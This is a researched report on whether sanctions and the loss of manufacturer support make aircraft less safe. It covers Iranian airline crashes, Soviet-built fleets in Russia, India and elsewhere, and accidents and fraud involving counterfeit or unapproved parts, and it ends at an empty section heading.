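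The Code of Federal Regulations' *Aircraft safety* (2012) made an exception to the sanctions, letting officials license exports case by case to keep civil aviation safe. According to Sanction Law (2025), a legal blog, the exception did not help Iran Air, Mahan Air or Yas Air, which were on an American blacklist. The *Statement of Licensing Policy* (2014) from OFAC, the Treasury office that runs the sanctions, later extended the exception to Iran Air but not to the other blacklisted airlines.

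Suppliers had several reasons to refuse even sales that Washington might have licensed. OFAC wanted full details of every transaction, the export classification of each American item and evidence that the sale was for flight safety. The supplier also needed a bank to take the payment, and many banks avoided Iran altogether. The International Court of Justice (2018) noted that foreign banks had cut ties with Iranian ones, which made it hard for Iran to pay even for food and medicine that the sanctions exempted.

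A part could also end up with a sanctioned airline. OFAC warned the industry that it had sanctioned ten organisations since early 2018 for supporting Mahan Air, including front companies that bought spare parts. For a large supplier, a small Iranian order was hardly worth the risk. The evidence for this is mostly indirect, because it shows why suppliers would refuse orders but not how often they did.

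### A short break, then a court order

Under the 2015 nuclear agreement, OFAC was willing to license sales of passenger aircraft, parts and repairs to Iran from January 2016. Iran Air ordered about 200 new aircraft but received only 16, three from Airbus and 13 from ATR, a French-Italian maker of turboprops. The United States left the agreement in May 2018, and the Treasury said it would cancel the Airbus and Boeing licences, according to ch-aviation's *Washington orders suppliers to axe Iran aircraft contracts*.

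Sanctions were eased for about two and a half years, which is too short to test whether better access to makers reduces accidents. Iranian airlines were having a fatal crash about once every two years, so even a period without one would have been weak evidence, and one occurred in February 2018. The easing does show how slowly an airline can renew its fleet after sanctions lift.

Iran sued the United States in July 2018 under a 1955 treaty of friendship. It argued that cancelled contracts left its airlines with old aircraft and too few parts, and kept them from training pilots to international standards. The United States replied that it still considered licences for aviation safety case by case, and that Iran's economic troubles could have other causes, including government mismanagement. It also promised to use its "best endeavours" on safety requests.

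The judges did not think that promise was enough. Airlines' contracts for parts appeared to have collapsed, and repair companies could no longer install components made under American licences. In *Alleged Violations of the 1955 Treaty of Amity* (2018), the International Court of Justice unanimously ordered the United States on October 3 to remove the obstacles its new measures had created for parts and services needed for aviation safety. The United States also had to grant the necessary licences and let payments through.

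This order was provisional, so the judges had to decide whether the sanctions could endanger passengers before a final ruling, not whether they had caused any crash. The United States then gave notice that it was ending the treaty, which lapsed exactly one year after the order, according to the law firm Sidley (2023).

On September 8, 2026, OFAC suspended the safety exception and sanctioned 27 more Iranian airlines. Epstein and colleagues note that OFAC will still consider safety requests case by case, so licensing may change less than the suspension suggests. The new sanctions may matter more, because they give banks and suppliers another reason to avoid the airlines.

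### How often did Iranian airliners crash?

From 2009 to 2018, Iranian airlines had five fatal crashes on passenger flights.

| Date | Flight | Aircraft | Country of design | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2009 | Caspian 7908 | Tupolev Tu-154 | Soviet Union | 168 |
| July 2009 | Aria Air 1525 | Ilyushin Il-62 | Soviet Union | 16 |
| January 2011 | Iran Air 277 | Boeing 727 | United States | 78 |
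| August 2014 | Sepahan 5915 | Antonov An-140 | Ukraine | About 40 |
| February 2018 | Iran Aseman 3704 | ATR 72 | France and Italy | 66 |

Calculating a crash rate requires an estimate of the number of flights. Iran had about 150 passenger aircraft in service just before the 2026 war. At three flights per aircraft each day, a fleet of that size would make about 1.6 million flights in ten years. Five crashes would be about three per million flights, compared with 0.2 per million worldwide in IATA's figures for 2025.

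That is 15 times the world rate, but the true gap could be much smaller. Five crashes are so few that the underlying rate could be anywhere from about one to seven per million. Two of them happened nine days apart in 2009, at the start of the decade, and leaving out that year lowers the estimate to two per million. Flying was also more dangerous worldwide in the 2010s than in 2025. Even so, Iran's rate was probably well above average.

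Sanctions may not explain the whole difference. Much of the world's air traffic is in richer countries with stronger regulators, so a comparison with countries of similar income would be fairer. Iranian pilots also fly over high mountains, often to small airports.

Three of the five aircraft were Soviet or Ukrainian designs, though Western types made up most of the fleet. Iran bought or leased Soviet-built airliners, and assembled the An-140 itself, partly because it could not freely buy Western ones. American sanctions did not stop Tupolev or Ilyushin from helping their customers, so the two crashes in 2009 are not evidence of what happens when an airline loses the manufacturer's support. But the sanctions may have led to deaths by pushing Iran towards riskier aircraft. Iran withdrew the Tu-154 from airline service in 2011.

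Only the other two crashes bear on Western support. If Western-built aircraft had made all 1.6 million flights, their rate would be 1.2 crashes per million flights. The real rate must be higher because other types made some of the flights. At the 2025 world rate, a fleet making 1.6 million flights would have roughly a one in 20 chance of two or more fatal crashes.

### What did investigators blame?

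Caspian 7908 is the clearest case of mechanical failure among the crashes examined here. Investigators traced the crash to an engine that broke apart in flight, but both the engine and the aircraft were Soviet-designed.

Iran Air 277 crashed after abandoning its approach to Urmia in bad weather. Two of its engines stopped because of ice and the crew's mishandling of the engines, according to Wikipedia's *Iran Air Flight 277*. Aviation Safety Network, an accident database, gives bad weather and the crew's failure to deal with it as the main cause. It also lists the aircraft's old technology and the lack of a suitable simulator for practising in such conditions.

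Sanctions could plausibly have contributed to both problems by making it harder to replace the aircraft or buy training. But more spare parts would not have modernised the Boeing's cockpit, and the aircraft was old but not worn out. It dated from 1974 and had flown only 9,019 hours, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Boeing 727-286 EP-IRP, Sunday 9 January 2011*. An airliner in regular use can fly that much in two and a half years.

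The crash of Iran Aseman Flight 3704 is the best evidence of a direct link to sanctions. The ATR 72 hit a mountain near Yasouj on February 18, 2018, killing everyone on board. *ATR 72, EP-ATS Accident Final Report* (2020), from Iran's Civil Aviation Organization, names the crew's actions as the main cause. The weather at Yasouj was below the airline's limits and the pilots should have diverted, but they descended to 15,000 feet, 500 feet below the safe minimum for the area. Air flowing over the mountains pushed the aircraft down at up to 3,000 feet a minute. The pilots then failed to recover from a stall, in which the wings lose lift.

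The aircraft lacked a system that warns pilots when its performance is deteriorating. A European airworthiness directive had required the system to be fitted by August 2015. Aseman tried several times to get the parts with ATR's help, but American sanctions prevented it.

ATR gave Aseman documents to support a request for a one-year delay, with extra training and new procedures in place of the missing system, but Aseman never sent the request to Iran's regulator. Its engineers deleted the directive from the software they used to track such orders, and the regulator's inspectors, who checked only a sample of the aircraft's records, did not notice.

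The same aircraft had been in storage since 2011. Aseman returned it to service in October 2017, nearly two years into the easing of sanctions, still without the system. But the airline does not seem to have ignored safety orders in general. Its own list, dated four days after the crash, showed 78 other directives that applied to the aircraft, all completed or scheduled.

The investigators listed the missing system as a contributing factor, but whether it would have saved the flight is unclear. The directive was about ice, and the French accident investigation agency found that ice had not significantly affected the aircraft's performance. The agency added that the speed, pitch and power readings already showed the aircraft losing energy. An extra warning might have made the pilots react sooner, or they might have missed it too.

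Full support from ATR would not have corrected several other failures. Iran's weather service had issued no warning of the mountain winds. Aseman had also paired two pilots whose medical restrictions barred them from flying together.

The crash of an American-designed Bell 212 helicopter on May 19, 2024, which killed President Ebrahim Raisi and seven others, led to a similar argument. Mohammad Javad Zarif, a former foreign minister, blamed American sanctions on aircraft parts. The US State Department answered that Iran had chosen to fly a 45-year-old helicopter in bad weather. Iran's armed forces later concluded that the helicopter flew into a mountain after meeting sudden thick fog, and found no maintenance problem that could have contributed.

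The official finding supports the American side on the immediate cause. But Iran's military was investigating its own helicopter and crew, so its finding deserves less trust than an independent one would. Better navigation equipment might have helped in the fog, even if nothing on the helicopter was broken.

### The fleet before and after the 2026 war

*Iran says over 20 passenger planes damaged in US-Israeli attacks* (Yeni Şafak, 2026) reports the best recent figures, given in April 2026 by Maqsoud Asadi Samani, head of Iran's airlines association. He said Iran had 250 to 300 passenger aircraft before the war, of which about 150 were flying and the rest were grounded by technical problems.

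That is a much larger idle share than the 19 per cent at Russia's main airlines in summer 2026. However, Iran's idle aircraft include many that airlines were keeping only for parts and would probably have scrapped if they could have bought replacements, so the figure exaggerates how many more aircraft Iran would be flying with the makers' help. *Irans Flottenkrise* (Mina, 2026) argues that Iran's own decisions, as well as sanctions, contributed to the fleet's condition.

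Iranian officials have given conflicting accounts of the war's damage to aircraft. On April 13, Bernama's *Iranian Airlines Say 60 Passenger Aircraft Out Of Service Due To War* (2026) attributed the figure of 60 to the airlines association. Four days later, a senior lawmaker said about 50 aircraft had been damaged, ten of them destroyed by direct hits, according to Iran International's *Iran says domestic flights could restart after truce, no major damage* (2026). Samani then said only about 20 had suffered major damage, leaving 130 in service.

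In August the transport minister, Farzaneh Sadeq, said the war had damaged or destroyed about 100 civilian aircraft, but reports of her figure disagree. Travel Extra's *Iran lost 100 civilian aircraft during 40-day war* reports that all of them were lost and that only eight had been flying before the attacks. Ajel News' *Iranian transport minister says war damaged 100 planes, 140 ships* (2026) reports that about 100 were damaged and eight were completely destroyed. Some of the disagreement may come from confusing damaged aircraft with destroyed ones, or working aircraft with those kept for parts.

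If Travel Extra's version is right, the war did more harm to Iran's airlines than the loss of eight working aircraft suggests, because the other 92 aircraft lost were sources of engines and spare parts. Iran had 100 to 150 idle passenger aircraft before the war, so it may have lost well over half of the aircraft it could strip. The airlines can keep flying for a while without them, but new faults will be harder to repair.

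Iran's state broadcaster, Press TV, reported in September that flights had resumed after the ceasefire (*27 Iranian airports damaged during war, air services restored after ceasefire*, 2026). Iran also planned to limit its losses by moving 36 aircraft to airports abroad, according to The Yeshiva World's *IRAN CONFIRMS AIRCRAFT RELOCATION*, but officials did not disclose how many left.

In October, Iran Air was preparing to resume flights within weeks with its only 747 Combi, an old jumbo jet that carries passengers and freight. Its A321, one of the three aircraft Airbus supplied while sanctions were eased, would have to wait, according to ch-aviation's *IranAir to resume B747 Combi ops, A321 will wait*.

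## What happened to Soviet-built aircraft when their design bureaus could no longer support them?

The break-up of the Soviet Union in 1991 left the makers of Soviet aircraft short of money and scattered among new countries, two of which, Russia and Ukraine, later went to war. Even customers who were willing to pay could not always get help. Grumman, Airbus and Boeing, by contrast, were healthy companies when governments stopped them from helping their customers.

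The outcomes varied widely. By 2025 about two in five of Russia's military Antonovs needed repair, and the main repair plant was nearly bankrupt. Yet Russia's worst recent crash of a Soviet-built airliner came from a mix-up over altimeter settings. India lost more than half its MiGs in accidents, although it had its own factories and help from Moscow, while Germany lost only one of its 24 MiGs.

### Who held the drawings

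Soviet design bureaus, such as Antonov in Kyiv and Mikoyan (designer of the MiGs) in Moscow, designed and tested aircraft, kept the drawings and, as the design authorities, decided which repairs were allowed. Separate factories built the aircraft and engines, and central plants overhauled them at fixed intervals. The bureaus, factories and plants all answered to ministries in Moscow, so it hardly mattered that they were in different republics.

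After 1991, where an aircraft's makers were based mattered a great deal. The An-24, a 50-seat turboprop airliner, had its design bureau, Antonov, in Kyiv and its engine maker, now called Motor Sich, in Zaporizhzhia. Both were in Ukraine, but many of the aircraft were in Russia. Support could still work while the two countries were on good terms. In 2009, Antonov and a factory in Voronezh, Russia, jointly certified new navigation and ground-warning equipment for the An-148, a small jet, at a Russian airline's request, according to the Interstate Aviation Committee's *About completion of activities on certification of Major modification of An-148-100 aircraft*.

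### Antonov's break with Russia

Antonov's links with Russian civil aviation took years to break after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. Antonov ended industrial cooperation on the An-148 in 2015, according to Interfax-Ukraine, when nearly all the An-148s in use were Russian. In 2017 it was still assessing the An-124 freighters of Volga-Dnepr, a Russian cargo airline. Euromaidan Press' *Russia's An-series military transports were designed in Kyiv* describes Antonov's links with Russia as collapsing almost overnight after the annexation, which may be true of military aircraft.

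Antonov said in Interfax's *Antonov enterprise ensures extended service life of foreign-operated An aircraft* that it supports these aircraft because international rules oblige a developer to keep its civil aircraft airworthy, whoever flies them. If it refused, it said, other countries could ban Antonov aircraft, including Ukrainian ones, or give its role to someone else. The company defended this support publicly because Ukrainian media had reported that it was resuming cooperation with Russia.

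Russian operators were trying to transfer the developer's role from Antonov to Ilyushin, a Russian design bureau. *Kyiv issues ultimatum against Moscow on international use of Antonov aircraft* reports that Antonov's president threatened to have their flights abroad banned. In Air Cargo News' *Antonov will move to ground Volga-Dnepr's An-124s only if support functions are*, Antonov said that it alone had the full design documents for the An-124 and that it had given its test results to nobody. Russia could appoint Ilyushin by decree, but Ilyushin's engineers would have to judge repairs without those documents and results. Janes (2019) reported that when Ilyushin planned to fit new equipment to the An-124 that year, Antonov disclaimed responsibility for the aircraft's safety and insisted that it no longer carry the "An" name.

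Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 ended most of the remaining support. Some may have continued, since Ukraine arrested Motor Sich's former president that October on suspicion of supplying Russia with helicopter parts.

The loss of Motor Sich, the Ukrainian engine maker, probably does not explain most of the engine failures on a Russian military list published by OsintFlow, a group that analyses open and leaked material. The list covers 24 incidents between December 29, 2025 and January 18, 2026, and engine failures were the largest group. OsintFlow quotes an aviation expert who traces Russia's engine problems to the loss of Ukrainian suppliers, but most of the failures were on Sukhoi fighters and Il-76 transports, which have Russian engines. Of the types with engine trouble, only the An-124 has Ukrainian engines. The list gives no flying hours, so it is unclear whether 24 incidents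 in three weeks is a high rate.

### Russia's military Antonovs

The most detailed evidence on the military fleet comes from internal letters and reports from Aviaremont, the state company that repairs Russian military aircraft. The private intelligence company Dallas obtained them, and the Ukrainian outlet Euromaidan Press described them. According to an August 2025 letter, about 368 An-12, An-26 and An-72 transports were in government service, and 143 of them needed repair.

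Aircraft due for repair make up 39 per cent of the total. The share available to fly could be higher or lower than the remaining 61 per cent, because some aircraft due for repair may still fly and some of the others may lack crews or parts.

Aviaremont's director told his superiors in December 2025 that the main Antonov repair plant, in Ivanovo, could not carry out the repairs. Russia made no spare parts for Antonov aircraft, had found no substitutes for key components and lacked a complete set of design documents. A document from May 2025 had warned that repairs would become impossible within 18 to 24 months (November 2026 to May 2027) unless the government acted. A parts programme costing about $300 million is due to get its first funding in 2029.

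The company was asking for money, so it had a reason to make things sound desperate, and Dallas presents the papers as proof that sanctions work. Bad management also caused some of the problems. The plant had already spent the advance payments for 14 contracted aircraft and was borrowing to pay wages. The defence ministry had not followed the maintenance schedules its minister approved in 2023.

Two military Antonovs crashed within four months. In December 2025 an An-22, a very large turboprop past its planned service life, broke up over the Ivanovo region on a test flight, killing all seven people aboard. Fakti's *Russian military aviation is sinking deep into a crisis* (2026), a reprint of the Dallas analysis, reports that the flight followed a scheduled repair. The Ivanovo plant claimed it had last worked on the aircraft in 2007, but Dallas found a letter from June 2025 asking the plant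 to work on it that August. The letter makes the plant's denial doubtful but does not establish what work the plant did or whether that work caused the crash.

An An-26 crashed in Crimea on March 31, 2026, with 29 people aboard. The defence ministry at first blamed a technical malfunction. By late August it had still not published a cause, and one theory was that the aircraft hit a cliff, according to Meduza's *Mediazona names 26 more troops killed in March's crash of an An-26* (2026).

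### Ukraine's substitute for a missing bureau

Ukraine's air force flew fighters designed in Moscow. A 2020 order from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, *Про затвердження Порядку технічного супроводження експлуатації виробів авіаційної техніки державної авіації*, set out who should do the design bureau's work when an aircraft's developer no longer supports it. It replaced an order from 2011, so some Ukrainian aircraft had lost their developer's supervision before the break with Russia.

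The ministry picks a repair company or manufacturer to take charge of each aircraft type. That company investigates failures and writes its own service bulletins to fix design faults, change the manuals or extend an aircraft's permitted life. It must test the work on a production aircraft before submitting a bulletin. A state research institute then reviews the bulletin, the customer signs it and the ministry approves it. The institute also collects failure data from the whole fleet, and the ministry can issue airworthiness directives.

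This restores a design authority, but the new company still lacks the bureau's original calculations and test results. The order allows the company to hire foreign developers where it needs them.

### An-24 and An-26 airliners in Russia

Russian regional airlines kept using the An-24 and its freighter version, the An-26, because they cope with cold weather and rough airstrips. In 2011 President Dmitry Medvedev called for the An-24's early retirement, but Russia later dropped a ban on scheduled An-24 flights because the country had too few replacements, according to Fear of Landing's *Angara Flight 2311* (2025). About 50 remained in Russian service in 2025.

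Two Siberian airlines, Angara and Polar, asked the government to let them fly their Antonovs for longer, blaming sanctions for the lack of new aircraft. Aviación al Día (2024) reported that the sanctions had also reduced access to parts. Novaya Gazeta Europe (2024) reported that Angara had about 100 of the aircraft, with an average age of 50 years, but that number fits Russia's whole civil fleet of the two Antonov models much better.

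The Interstate Aviation Committee and AeroInside, the incident site that published *Angara AN24 at Tynda on Jul 24th 2025*, record several accidents to these aircraft. The table also includes the 2021 crash at Palana, in Kamchatka, but is not a complete list.

| Date | Type | Place | Deaths | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | An-26 | Belaya Gora | 0 | Crew landed on a flood plain in snow, mistaking it for the runway |
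| June 2019 | An-24 | Nizhneangarsk | 2 | Engine failed; aircraft left the runway and hit a building |
| July 2021 | An-26 | Palana | 28 | Flew into a cliff on approach |
| August 2022 | An-24 | Ust-Kut | 0 | Wing tip struck the ground on landing |
| July 2025 | An-24 | Tynda | 48 | Flew into a hill on approach |

Only the Nizhneangarsk accident clearly began with a mechanical failure.

A rough accident rate can be estimated from the aircraft that crashed at Tynda, which had averaged about 780 flights a year. If 100 aircraft flew that often from 2014 to 2025, they made about 940,000 flights, and the three fatal accidents in the table would give a rate of about three per million flights. That is close to the rough figure for Iran and about 15 times the world rate in 2025. The fleet size is a guess, and with so few accidents, the underlying rate could be anywhere from under one to about nine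 per million. These aircraft also serve remote airfields with bad weather and few navigation aids, where even a new aircraft would face more danger than usual.

### The Angara crash at Tynda

On July 24, 2025, an Angara Airlines An-24 hit a wooded hill while preparing to land at Tynda, in Russia's Far East, killing all 48 people on board. The aircraft dated from 1976 and had flown 58,014 hours, according to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, and its airworthiness certificate was valid until 2036.

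The Interstate Aviation Committee finished its investigation in January 2026 and traced the crash to a confusion over altitude. An altimeter measures air pressure, so the crew must set a reference pressure. It shows altitude above sea level when set to QNH and height above the airfield when set to QFE. Tynda's airport is about 600 metres above sea level, so a crew using QNH needs a reading of about 1,500 metres to fly 900 metres above the airfield. The Angara crew had set QNH but followed heights meant for QFE, so they flew about 600 metres too low.

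Several other failures let the mistake go uncorrected. The crew were not properly prepared for airfields that had switched to QNH, and they did not check that their pressure setting matched the heights they were following. The controller gave them a QNH value they had not asked for. The airport's secondary radar was out of order, so the controller could not see their altitude.

The aircraft's ground-proximity warning system should have sounded an alarm about five minutes before impact, according to simulations by the system's developer. FlightGlobal reported that investigators concluded the crew had most likely silenced the alarm with a button, which the rules forbid during flight. The system automatically turns the alarm back on below 15 metres, and the voice recorder picked up a warning 3.7 seconds before the crash.

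A separate criminal investigation largely supported the finding of crew error and found nothing wrong with the fuel, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *В СК РФ рассказали о ходе расследования авиакатастрофы Ан-24 под Тындой* (2026). A court closed the case against the captain in October 2026 because he had died in the crash, according to Kommersant's *Прекращено дело командира разбившегося под Тындой Ан-24 в связи с его гибелью* (2026).

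The altitude error is enough to explain the crash without a mechanical fault, so neither the aircraft's age nor the loss of Antonov's support explains much of it. New parts and bulletins from Kyiv would not have corrected the altimeter setting. Age did hamper the investigation, because the flight data recorder used magnetic tape, which burned and left investigators without a detailed record of the engines and controls.

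The airline Angara had serious maintenance problems. A month before its An-24 crashed, inspectors found paperwork crediting work to staff who had not been on duty, and checks done without the necessary tools. After the crash, the regulator withdrew Angara's right to maintain its own aircraft, and it grounded the airline that November. If a broken part had caused the crash, it would have been hard to tell whether the loss of the maker's support or the airline's carelessness was responsible.

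### Small carriers in Africa

After 1991, many An-12 and An-26 freighters went to small cargo airlines in Africa, often in countries with weak aviation regulators. The European Union, for example, bars every airline licensed in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Antonov was willing to support foreign operators of its aircraft, and the African airlines' home countries were not at war with Ukraine.

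Some owners did not use that help. In November 2015 an An-12 crashed just after taking off from Juba, in South Sudan, and killed about 40 people. Antonov said the aircraft had missed required maintenance and was not airworthy. Crashes like this hurt the An-12's reputation, but they are weak evidence about the effects of losing support when the operator had not kept up with the maker's requirements. Calculating an accident rate would require flight totals, which small cargo airlines seldom publish.

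### India's MiG-21s and An-32s

India flew the MiG-21 from 1963 until September 2025. In 2012 its defence minister told parliament that India had lost 482 of its 872 MiGs, of all types, in accidents since 1971. The accidents killed 171 pilots. On average, India lost about 1.4 per cent of the 872 each year. The same calculation for the US Navy's F-14s up to 1989 gives about 1 per cent. The comparison is crude, because neither service owned all its aircraft at once, but it suggests India's losses were less unusual than the total makes them seem.

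Lost support cannot be the main reason for India's MiG-21 crashes. India built most of its MiG-21s itself under licence, and the crash count covers two decades in which the Soviet Union still existed. Russian companies later helped to modernise about 125 of the aircraft. The MiG-21 has a single engine and lands fast. Until India began receiving Hawk jet trainers in 2007, its pilots moved to the MiG-21 from much slower aircraft.

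In 2009 India agreed to pay Ukraine about $400 million to modernise roughly 100 An-32s, military transports from Antonov, and extend their lives. Ukrainian workshops were to do the first 40, and an Indian air force depot at Kanpur the rest, using Ukrainian kits. After 2014 Ukraine's conflict with Russia disrupted the supply of parts, and the work at Kanpur fell behind, although Antonov had not refused to help.

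India has since lost an An-32 over the Bay of Bengal in 2016, with 29 people aboard, and another in the mountains of Arunachal Pradesh in 2019, with 13 aboard. Searchers did not find the 2016 wreck until 2024, so that crash is poor evidence for any particular cause.

### Germany's MiG-29s

Germany inherited 24 MiG-29s from East Germany in 1990 and flew them until 2004. The aircraft came with East German pilots and mechanics who knew them, but their old supply system was gone. In 1993 the German aerospace company DASA and Russian partners, including the MiG's manufacturer, set up a joint company to supply parts and technical support. The Russian partners needed the money, and Germany had the engineers to adapt the aircraft to Western equipment and procedures.

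The German air force lost one MiG-29 in an accident in 14 years, or 4 per cent of the fleet. It then sold 22 of the others to Poland for one euro each, and Poland kept them in service. Organised support probably helped, but Germany also had an easier task than Russia's regional airlines because its MiG-29s were about two years old when it took them over. The An-24 that crashed at Tynda flew for more than 30 years beyond the age at which Germany gave up its MiG-29s.

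## What goes wrong when operators turn to unapproved and counterfeit parts?

An operator that has lost the maker's support can usually buy parts elsewhere. Russian airlines buy through traders in several countries, and Iran got some of its F-14 parts from thieves inside the US Navy. Many such parts are as good as those an ordinary customer receives, but a few are not, and the buyer has lost much of what would help it tell them apart.

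The best evidence comes from operators under no embargo. Weak pins and sleeves in the tail of a Norwegian airliner helped cause a crash that killed 55 people in 1989. Between 2019 and 2023 a British trader sold more than 60,000 engine parts with forged papers. Investigators did not blame unapproved parts for Iran's best-documented airliner crashes, but crashes caused by such parts are so rare that this is weak evidence that the parts are safe.

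### Tracing a part from factory to aircraft

Suppose a factory makes a batch of bolts for a jet engine. Its inspectors check them against the approved design and sign a release certificate identifying the part and its origin. Each dealer passes the papers on with the bolts. When the bolts reach an airline's stores, an inspector compares them, their packaging and their papers with the order, and a mechanic later records which batch went into which engine. A used part needs a certificate from the approved workshop that repaired it, and often a record of how long it has flown.

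A part's papers record things an inspector cannot see. Two bolts can have the same shape and alloy, yet one may be half as strong because the factory left out the heat treatment. Testing a suspect part often destroys it, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Bogus Parts* (1994). Operators must also remove some parts after a fixed number of hours or flights, however good they look, and without a record of past use nobody knows how many remain. If a batch turns out to be defective, an airline without batch records cannot tell which of its parts came from it.

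An unapproved part lacks valid proof that it was made, repaired or stored to the approved standard. The American regulator, the FAA, points out in *Detecting and Reporting Suspected Unapproved Parts* (2016) that such a part may still be sound, and that an approved part may be defective or worn out.

The FAA also tells buyers to be wary of prices or delivery times well below those of other sellers. Checking for low prices is of little use to an embargoed buyer. Russian airlines usually pay far more than the market price, so a seller would not need to offer them a low price to sell them a bad part.

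### Which unapproved parts are likelier to fail?

A genuine part sold illegally is usually no more likely to fail than any other, if it is undamaged. In 1992 thieves stole more than $1 million of such parts from a Miami supplier. Subcontractors sometimes make more parts than the manufacturer ordered and sell the extras cheaply. Those are a little riskier because they haven't gone through the manufacturer's quality checks.

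Used parts sold as new are more dangerous. Five employees of a Florida supplier pleaded guilty in a case involving worn-out engine starters with fresh paint and false certification numbers. Some of the starters had cracked housings.

An unapproved copy can still be good. The US Army, for example, hires small companies to make helicopter parts from its own drawings, and these count as unapproved if they reach a civilian operator.

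Counterfeiters have little reason to pay for treatments that the buyer will not notice. In 1991 a United Airlines mechanic became suspicious of a spacer, a metal ring that separates rotating parts of an engine. Pratt & Whitney, the engine's maker, found that the ring was a third as hard as it should have been. It would have failed after about 600 hours of use instead of 6,000.

Most unapproved parts are probably harmless. American government investigators estimated in the early 1990s that the country's stocks could contain $1 billion worth of them. Auditors classed about 39 per cent of a $32 million stock of parts belonging to the FAA as unapproved, though the FAA disputed their criteria. Yet the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American accidents, linked bogus parts to only 14 accidents and incidents between 1984 and 1992, in which four people died. The true number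 may be higher, because fire and impact can destroy the evidence.

### Partnair Flight 394

A Convair 580 operated by the Norwegian charter airline Partnair crashed on September 8, 1989, on a flight from Oslo to Hamburg. The aircraft was built in 1953, and a previous owner had replaced its piston engines with turboprops. Norway's accident investigators investigated the crash for more than three years, and Flight Safety Foundation quotes their report at length.

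Four pins, each in a metal sleeve, held the aircraft's fin to its body. A Canadian workshop, Kelowna Flightcraft, had replaced all four sets in 1986. The two front pins and all four sleeves were too soft, with little more than half the required strength. Their composition and dimensions were correct, so the manufacturer had probably failed to harden them after machining, and an inspector could not have found the fault by measuring them.

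The soft metal wore quickly, leaving gaps that let the fin shake. The crew and passengers could not tell the shaking from the aircraft's normal vibration, but it left double lines on the flight recorder's trace, starting about 330 flying hours before the crash.

The workshop had a chance to catch the wear in July 1989. An airworthiness directive required an inspection of the fin's attachments, which meant taking out the pins. The staff left them in and used ultrasonic equipment instead. Partnair's inspector refused to approve this, and the airline postponed the check until the aircraft was back in Norway, as the directive allowed.

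Someone noticed that one pin had rotated and that black particles were coming out around it. The workshop replaced that pin and its sleeve but not the other three sets. This changed the stiffness of the joint and probably made things worse. The recorder picked up the vibration on 15 of the last 24 flights.

On the day of the crash, one of the two main generators was not working properly, so the crew ran a small auxiliary engine in the tail throughout the flight to replace its power. One of that engine's supports was a crude welded piece of unknown origin, and it had already broken. The investigators thought the loose engine affected how the tail shook.

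At 22,000 feet the vibration became flutter, in which a surface takes energy from the airflow and moves further with each swing. The rudder jammed to the left and the aircraft rolled. The tail broke up, both wings failed and the wreckage fell into the sea.

The soft parts were only one reason the aircraft was destroyed. The official cause given in Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Convair CV-580 LN-PAA, Friday 8 September 1989* includes substandard installation and inspection. If the workshop had removed the pins in July, it would have seen unacceptable wear on all four. Partnair was also close to bankruptcy and had put off repairs to keep the aircraft flying.

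Nobody proved that the pins and sleeves were counterfeit. Kelowna had bought such parts from five suppliers since 1984, but until 1987 it kept no record of which supplier's parts went into which aircraft. The investigators therefore could not tell whether someone had cheated or made an honest mistake, or where the rest of the batch had gone.

Partnair was not under an embargo, but it had patchier support than most airlines. When another company converts an aircraft as heavily as this one, it takes over much of the original maker's role, and information can fail to reach operators. Not all operators knew that other turboprop Convairs had suffered tail vibrations.

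### The forged certificates of AOG Technics

In June 2023, engineers at TAP Air Portugal's maintenance company were repairing a CFM56, an engine used on older Boeing 737s and Airbus A320s. They saw wear on a damper, a part that reduces vibration, although its papers described it as new. TAP asked Safran, the French company that makes the engine with General Electric, about the part. Safran found that the signature on the certificate was not an employee's and that the order numbers were wrong. The two makers later found more than 90 other forged certificates, according to Petersen (2023), in *Fake Boeing and Airbus Engine Parts Found*.

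All of them led to AOG Technics, a London dealer that Jose Alejandro Zamora Yrala ran from his home in Surrey. He altered genuine certificates on his computer and invented quality managers to sign documents. Between January 2019 and July 2023 he sold more than 60,000 parts with forged certificates for £6.9 million, according to the Serious Fraud Office's *SFO secures 4-year prison sentence for aircraft parts fraud*.

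That works out at about £115 a part. Insurance Journal's *Jet Engine Maker CFM Says Suspect Parts Reached its Own Repair Shops* (2023) reported that most were nuts, bolts and similar items, but some were turbine blades. Aviation Week's *UK Serious Fraud Office Secures Conviction In AOG Technics Case* reported that thousands were second-hand. A second-hand part may have years of life left, but nobody can tell without genuine paperwork.

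By early October 2023, CFM, the makers' joint company, had counted 126 affected engines. Insurance Journal's *GE, Safran Find Bogus Parts on More Jet Engines in AOG Probe* (2023) put the count at 145 later that month, with more than half of the engines removed from service. Sixteen of the first 126 were in CFM's own workshops, because it had unknowingly bought some of the parts through other dealers. If forged papers could fool the engine's maker, an embargoed airline would have little hope of spotting them without help.

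Airlines and manufacturers lost an estimated £39.3 million, nearly six times what AOG had charged for the parts. The Serious Fraud Office described a risk to public safety but reported no accident. The measurable harm was to aircraft availability, because airlines grounded planes to remove parts they could no longer trust. Zamora pleaded guilty to fraudulent trading in December 2025, and on February 23, 2026 a court sentenced him to four years and eight months in prison.

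### What did embargoed buyers get?

Iran's main foreign source of F-14 parts in the early 1980s was the US Navy's supply system. From 1981, members of a smuggling ring on three aircraft carriers ordered about $25 million worth of parts beyond what the ships needed and diverted them to Iran, according to Salisbury. The authorities uncovered the ring in 1985 and arrested eight people over thefts from one of the carriers, the USS Kitty Hawk. The trade continued, and in 1998 an Iranian-born American received five years in prison for trying to smuggle F-14 parts, Michigan Public reports.

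These parts came from Navy stock, so they were probably about as reliable as the ones the Navy fitted to its own aircraft. Iran's problem with them was that arrests could cut off the supply at any time.

South Africa used similar methods while under a United Nations arms embargo. In 1987 American prosecutors charged five people with shipping aircraft parts to South Africa and Iran. Salisbury reports that over seven years their network sent the South African Air Force 79 shipments worth $2.4 million, mostly for C-130 freighters. The shipments averaged about $30,000 each, so this network alone could not have kept the fleet flying.

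Military surplus was another possible source. The Pentagon sold spare F-14 parts to the public until 2007, when it stopped for fear they would reach Iran. Surplus can be unused stock or scrap. Flight Safety Foundation cites a former federal agent who said that dealers bought scrapped military components for as little as $1, forged their histories and sold them for about $1,000. An embargoed buyer could therefore get parts that were genuine but worn out.

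The risk therefore depends heavily on the source, as it does with pirated software, where only some copies come bundled with malware. Salisbury warns that the quality of black-market spares is far from guaranteed, but nobody seems to have published their failure rates.

### Has an unapproved part brought down an embargoed aircraft?

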